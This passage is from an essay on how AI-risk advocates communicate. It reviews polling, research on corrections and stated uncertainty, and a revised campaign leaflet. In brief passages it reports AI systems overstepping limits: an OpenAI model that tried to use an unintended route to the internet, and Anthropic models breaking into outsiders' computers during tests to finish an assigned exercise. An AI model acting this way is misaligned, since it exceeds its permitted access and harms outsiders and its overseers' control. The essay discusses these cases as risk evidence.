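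Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and doubts that such claims are purely cynical marketing, but he objects to the authority people give them. He says that Hubinger's 10 percent seems plucked out of thin air and that nobody has asked Hubinger how he got it. He is also unimpressed by Bernie Sanders, who told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are saying this. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel prize for his work on AI, but Ball reports that his claims about AI and consciousness make cognitive scientists despair.

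Ball is largely right about this. Hubinger's job qualifies him to judge whether anybody knows how to align a superintelligence, and he says nobody does. It qualifies him much less to judge whether a misaligned system could kill every human being, which is partly a question about war, disease and power stations. A reader should give his opinion much more weight on alignment than on extinction, and should treat the 10 percent as a personal estimate until he explains it. Carlsmith's figure is no more certain, but it is broken into six parts, so anyone can see which of them they would change.

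Sanders's remark also shows how a field can invite this kind of blame. When supporters say that "the experts" are warning us, they ask the audience to trust every speaker more because of Hinton's Nobel prize, so they should not be surprised if the audience also blames every speaker for Hinton's mistakes. An advocate who names the person and the claim gains less from the prize, but also loses less credibility when Hinton says something odd about consciousness.

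Ball's larger claim, that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public, fits poorly with his own account of the story's origins. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the industry to stop. Turing and Wiener were worrying decades before there was an industry to promote. Companies may well have found the story useful and spread it further, but they didn't start it.

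He also says that phrases like "gone rogue" hide the people responsible. Melanie Mitchell described the OpenAI case similarly, saying that the engineers had turned off safeguards, accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. OpenAI was careless, but the worry about AI has never depended on operators being careful. Mitchell concedes much of the premise that people may fail to stop a dangerous system when she says the engineers needed to be paying attention. Holding OpenAI responsible also leaves open the question of why the model tried to use the route to the internet.

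These critics' main fear is that alarm distracts from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no sign of that in the short run. Jones has a different worry, that people who hear one inflated claim after another can no longer tell which to believe. Nobody has tested this. In the same essay he calls the existential threat "very real", giving the example of rogue AI building biological weapons, but he complains that the people shouting about it have made it sound ridiculous.

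### What the polls show

If Jones were right about the public, surveys might show some sign of it. Mistakes and exaggerations were already common in the AI debate by 2023, when the drone story and the story about GPT-4 hiring a human spread worldwide. Pew, the polling company YouGov, and Bentley University with Gallup each ran one of the three surveys below, all of adults in the United States.

| Survey | Answer | 2023 | 2025 |
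|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 50% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race | 46% | 43% |
| Bentley–Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% |
| Bentley–Gallup | Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% |

In 2021, concern on Pew's question was 37 percent. It jumped after ChatGPT appeared and stayed at the new level through two years of viral anecdotes and debunkings. Worry about extinction also changed little. Concern did ease in the Bentley–Gallup figures. People may have stopped believing the warnings, but it could equally be that many had started using chatbots and come to no harm.

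By 2026 there was little sign that public worry about AI had eased. In an NBC News poll that March, 57 percent of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent said the opposite. Support for regulation is also strong in Britain, at 89 percent according to research Jones cites from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. Jones thinks criti-hype has diluted the public's judgement, but most of the public agrees with him that AI should be regulated.

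So the polls show no collapse in public concern, but this is weak evidence that mistakes did no harm, because concern might have risen further without them. People heard about the false drone story in the same years that they heard about deepfakes, job losses and much better chatbots. If mistakes lowered concern by 3 points while new products raised it by 5, a poll would show a rise of 2, and nobody could work out the separate effects from that figure. Also, someone who tells Pew that she is concerned may be thinking about her job, in which case a mistake about extinction gives her no reason to change her answer.

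Trust is harder still to measure. In 2025 Pew found that 59 percent of the public and 55 percent of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. Some of the most prominent warnings now come from people at those companies, so this distrust can make the warnings either more or less believable. Someone who distrusts Anthropic might conclude that its product is dangerous or that Hubinger is issuing warnings to attract business, and would give Pew the same answer in either case.

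All of these national polls came before Coxon's thread, so they can't measure its effect. Even a poll taken the week after could easily have missed it. Suppose one American adult in ten heard that he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, and one in five of those stopped trusting people who warn about AI. That would be 2 percent of adults, or more than five million people, but two separate polls of 1,000 people can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 4 points. To detect it, a pollster would have to question the same large group before and after, and ask which of them had heard about the mistake.

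## What corrections and narrower claims do for trust

The leaflet's author has to decide whether to admit his error about Rotterdam. Most people who took a leaflet never saw the reporter's correction, so he could keep quiet. If he admits the error, he may lose the trust of readers who would never have known about it. Researchers have measured how much such admissions reduce trust, but they have studied scientists and news organisations, not people who warn about AI.

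### Owning up

Scientists fear admitting mistakes more than they need to. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a study. Some imagined the study was their own and predicted how colleagues would react. Others imagined it was somebody else's and gave their own reaction. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean a worse reputation, the first group expected 2.87 and the second group gave 2.24. The second group gave 2.09 to a colleague who said he seemed to have been wrong and 2.38 to one who insisted the effect was real.

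The public seems to agree. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, told 4,786 American adults about a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, then asked them to rate X again after various later events. If X repeated the study, failed to get the same result and published the failure, ratings of X's ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of X's ethics by 0.44. If X dismissed the failure, both fell by about 0.3. X's reputation fell most when X moved on to other questions without ever checking the result. But each participant rated every version of the story, so participants could easily guess which behaviour the researchers might admire.

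Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, avoided that problem by showing each participant only one version. In two experiments, 702 German speakers read interviews with invented psychologists. In the first, the psychologist said either that an old study of his had weaknesses and was probably not quite right, or that it had no weaknesses. Readers thought the self-critical psychologist was more honest and well-meaning, but not more competent, and they didn't expect his future findings to be more credible.

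The second experiment added a version in which the psychologist expressed no view about his old results. The credibility of his future work averaged 4.28 out of 6 when he called the old results preliminary, 4.24 when he said nothing, and 3.63 when he called them definite. Sounding certain made him considerably less credible, but self-criticism made him no more credible than silence. According to the paper's summary, self-correction increases credibility, which is true only in comparison with calling the results definite.

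A promise to do better had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the psychologist also said whether he would adopt reforms such as making his data public. His credibility was about 2.9 if he refused and about 4.2 if he agreed. The leaflet's author could make a similar promise by saying he will ring the warehouse next time. Such promises warrant a little caution, though, because the psychologist gained as much from promising some reforms as from promising many, and nobody in the experiment found out whether he kept his word.

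Doubting an old study is also a milder admission than "I printed a false story". Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is closer to the leaflet's case, in which a science blogger admitted overstating some research. Readers thought he was less expert, but more honest and better intentioned, than if he had admitted nothing. Readers would probably judge the leaflet's author the same way, which isn't a bad result for him, since they never took him for an expert.

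### When a correction costs trust

News organisations lose some trust when they correct themselves. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023), 2,862 Americans saw an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. The real CBC had published this man's story and later retracted it. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from the CBC, a critic questioning the story, both or neither. The table shows how each group differed from people who saw neither, on four-point scales.

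| What participants saw | Accuracy of belief about the story | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction greatly reduced belief in the claim. Among people who saw no correction, 63 percent thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the retraction. The retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.91 standard deviations and lowered trust by only 0.12. An article in Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, argued that news organisations should publish corrections despite a short-term loss of credibility.

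These results conflict with the studies of scientists less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Fetterman and Sassenberg compared admitting a known failure with denying it. Freitag and colleagues compared people who heard the CBC admit an error with people who never heard of the error. The second group trusted the CBC slightly more, but only because they didn't know about its mistake.

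The earlier example of careful and careless authors can reproduce both patterns. Suppose that careful authors own up to 90 percent of their errors and careless ones to 30 percent. With the same error rates and starting trust as before, if a reader checks one claim and learns of an error because the author admitted it, the chance that he is careful is:

(0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

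If somebody else exposes the error and the author won't admit it, the same calculation gives about 0.09. Admitting the error therefore leaves him with somewhat less trust than if nobody had noticed it, but much more than if he were caught. On these invented figures, keeping quiet preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 19 percent. An obscure volunteer might face a risk that low, but a prominent writer on AI risk, with dozens of critics checking every page, probably doesn't.

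In the table, people who saw both the critic's message and the retraction trusted the CBC less than people who saw only the critic's message. This seems to conflict with the explanation above, because admitting the error seemed to reduce trust even after someone else had raised the problem. However, the critic only asked why anyone had relied on such a source, and 53 percent of the people who saw that message alone still believed the story, so most of them hadn't learned that the CBC had made an error. In experiments where an invented news report clearly stated that a study had failed to replicate, readers trusted a scientist who admitted being wrong more than one whom the reporter hadn't contacted.

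Who reports an error first may also matter, since Lu and colleagues found no loss of citations to scientists' earlier papers when they had reported the error themselves. The order of the messages made no measurable difference to trust in the CBC, but participants read them within moments of each other, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a two-month delay like the climate panel's over the Himalayan glaciers.

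An audience's expectations also affect how much trust it loses. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues that disclosing conflicts of interest can lower trust because people wrongly expect science to have none. Freitag and colleagues similarly found that corrections did the most damage among people who trusted the media most. Corrections may also reduce trust in sources that didn't make the error. In two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the news.

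A good correction of the leaflet would withdraw the false explanation and give the true one, since otherwise many readers will go on picturing an AI locking the man in. It could say: "Our last leaflet said that an AI locked a man in a cold store. It didn't. The door handle had frozen, and the building has no AI. We printed the story without checking it, and we now check every story with the people involved." "AI 2027" went further by paying a critic for finding its mistakes.

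### Ranges and vague hedges

A writer can also avoid some corrections by saying at the start how uncertain a claim is. Many communicators fear that this will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, one group read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" about the estimate, which could be somewhat higher or lower.

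The range reduced trust much less than the vague verbal statement did. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.03 with a range, which could easily be chance, and by 0.21 with a verbal statement. A statistician would want a modest loss of trust in the number, because readers who had taken the figure as exact now know it is uncertain.

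In a further test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding a range to the unemployment figure made it seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. Writers can't get the same result by adding "estimated", because readers in these experiments didn't take the word as a sign of uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the research concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers is fine when talking to the public.

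Unemployment figures describe the present, whereas the disputed claims about AI are mostly forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same pattern for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. They then gave 2,309 people in Britain an estimate of daily deaths for either the past week or the next. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Giving a range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number or its source for either past or future figures. A vague statement that the number was uncertain again reduced trust in the number.

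The evidence is mixed. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range of predicted deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single figure. In their own experiments, they never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, although giving people probabilities did raise it in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment on salting roads.

Ranges in the AI debate are also far wider than any of these. Lifland's 10 and 90 percent dates for an Automated Coder were 43 years apart, and Carlsmith's low and high estimates of catastrophe were 1 and 40 percent. Readers may decide that someone who gives such a range doesn't know anything. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, it made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because the participants didn't know what range was normal.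 A forecaster who gives a wide range should therefore explain why it's wide. The range may still do some harm, but probably less than "nobody really knows", the phrase cautious people tend to use.

### The leaflet, revised

The leaflet's author can now ask, for each claim in his text, what would happen to the conclusion if that claim were false. Four of his seven sentences need work. The other three can stay as they are: companies are racing to build such machines, nobody knows how to give them the intended goals, and if people can't stop such a machine, they lose control for good.

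| Before | After |
|---|---|
| A machine with the wrong goals has every reason to gather money and influence, and to stop us from switching it off. | A machine with the wrong goals could have reason to gather money and influence, and to stop us from switching it off. Imagine an AI that runs a warehouse. It can't ship anything while it's switched off. |
| This will happen by 2029. | This could happen within our lifetimes. In August 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland saw a 50 percent chance that AI could replace an AI company's programmers by January 2030, and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. |
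| Last winter the AI that runs a warehouse in Rotterdam locked the night manager in a cold store when he tried to shut it down. | In 2026 the company Anthropic reported that its AI models had broken into outsiders' computers during tests. They were trying to finish an assigned exercise. |
| The typical AI expert says there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe us out. | The research group AI Impacts lists estimates of the chance that AI will wipe us out or leave us similarly powerless. The typical answer ranges from 0.4 to 5 percent, depending on which experts you ask. |

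The Rotterdam story fails the test, so it should be cut. The warehouse can stay as an illustration because the word "imagine" marks it as hypothetical, and nobody can debunk it by checking whether it happened. The Anthropic case is evidence only for the premise about goals, so it belongs after the sentence that states that premise, and the author has to avoid presenting it as a machine that wanted power.

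The new version of the leaflet separates what could happen from when, because the author had found no forecaster who said that people would lose control by 2029. Forecasters had given dates for the arrival of certain abilities, so the leaflet now gives dates for only one of those. Readers may still mistake a probability for a promise. In an article from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the physicist Donna Strickland recalls someone who believed that scientists had promised a practical quantum computer within 20 years and failed to deliver it. Researchers often mean "within 20 years" as a loose estimate, but other people take it as a deadline.

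The author should keep the survey figure for readers like the commuter, who can't judge the argument themselves. He had read AI Impacts' summary but none of the surveys behind it, so he should cite the summary. Naming a source also lets readers check it, and many say they care about that. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 survey of American adults in which 68 percent said that open data and methods mattered when they decided whether to believe a scientific finding.

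The new leaflet is more than 50 percent longer than the old one and duller, so a campaigner would be right to ask whether anyone will finish it. It also includes some experts' estimate that the danger is 0.4 percent, which a few readers will find reassuring.

### The case for a vivid leaflet

A careful statement can't persuade people who never read it. Ebersole and colleagues asked people to compare a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. Most thought the first was the better and more ethical scientist, but they expected the second to be more celebrated. Psychology researchers who answered the same questions also expected the second to be more likely to get and keep a job.

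A critic complained that the title "AI 2027" sacrificed the authors' credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. One supporter understood the concern but thought no other title would have attracted as much attention, and that it was worth it even if AGI arrived later, provided readers understood the dangers. Another supporter thought the year would hardly matter. If AI had changed the world by the end of 2027, nobody would complain about the title, and if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

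One of the scenario's authors recalled that the team chose the name by survey. His first choice, "What 2027 Looks Like", also contained the year. In hindsight he thought that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement. A reader pointed out that this title would have misled people in another way, because the scenario is mostly about how and when superintelligence arrives and spends only a few paragraphs on what it looks like.

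Forecasters also have an honest reason to publish a date. Someone who expects AGI within two years should say so, because other people can then prepare, and can hold the forecaster to account if it doesn't happen. "Within our lifetimes" is safer for the author partly because decades will pass before anyone can show it was wrong.

Caution can also go too far. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is meant to assume as little as possible. Its first premise is that AI will probably change life on Earth faster and more dramatically than anything since our species began. Its second is that such change is hard to steer, especially when powerful groups want different things. It concludes that the result *could* be terrible for people, and deliberately leaves out how likely that is.

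Almost any mistake about chatbots or dates would leave this argument intact. But a reader can agree that a terrible result is possible, as she already does about asteroids, without changing what she does. The argument doesn't tell her how likely that result is, and she may suspect that the author is hiding an estimate. It has only two premises, but the first is at least as bold as anything in Carlsmith's list. Critics such as Barnett and colleagues, who want something definite to answer, would also find very little in it to respond to.

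### When a misleading claim works

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people who take the careful leaflet read it to the end, and 300 of every 1,000 finish the misleading one with the Rotterdam story. The misleading leaflet will still keep more readers unless at least a third of those 300 hear about the mistake and stop listening. Corrections reach few people, and the CBC lost very little trust when it retracted its story, so the misleading leaflet might well keep the larger audience. Anyone who opposes exaggeration only because it backfires would then have to support it.

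The better objection is that misleading people is wrong even when it works. The commuter trusted the leaflet because he couldn't check it. An author who uses that trust to make him more frightened than the evidence justifies is making the decision for him, and a company that wanted to make him less frightened could use the same excuse. A campaigner who defends a small deception on the grounds that it helps prevent human extinction would need to be sure that the danger is real and that his remedy would help, but someone willing to print the Rotterdam story has shown that he doesn't check claims very carefully.

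This objection applies to misleading claims, and vivid claims needn't mislead. The imaginary warehouse is vivid but not misleading, as is a scenario that readers recognise as a scenario. "AI 2027" is a harder case. It explained its uncertainty on its website, but it was predictable that far more people would see only the title. It stated nothing false, but a subtitle giving the range of dates could have prevented much of the misunderstanding.

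An experiment could test whether a more accurate title attracts less attention. A researcher could offer people the same scenario under a title with only a year, a title with the year and a range, or a title with no date. She would record how many people opened the scenario, how many finished it, and what date they thought it predicted. If about a quarter of people opened it, she would need roughly 1,250 people per title to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. If the title with a range attracted as many readers as the title with only a year, writers could include the range without losing readers.

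Measuring the damage to credibility would take longer, because the researcher would have to return to the same people after the forecast year had passed, tell them what had happened, and offer them something new by the same authors. If people who had seen only the year were much less willing to open it, the title's critics would be right that it damages credibility. Its defenders would be right about the consequences if those people were just as willing, but they would still have to explain why it was acceptable to let so many people misunderstand the forecast.
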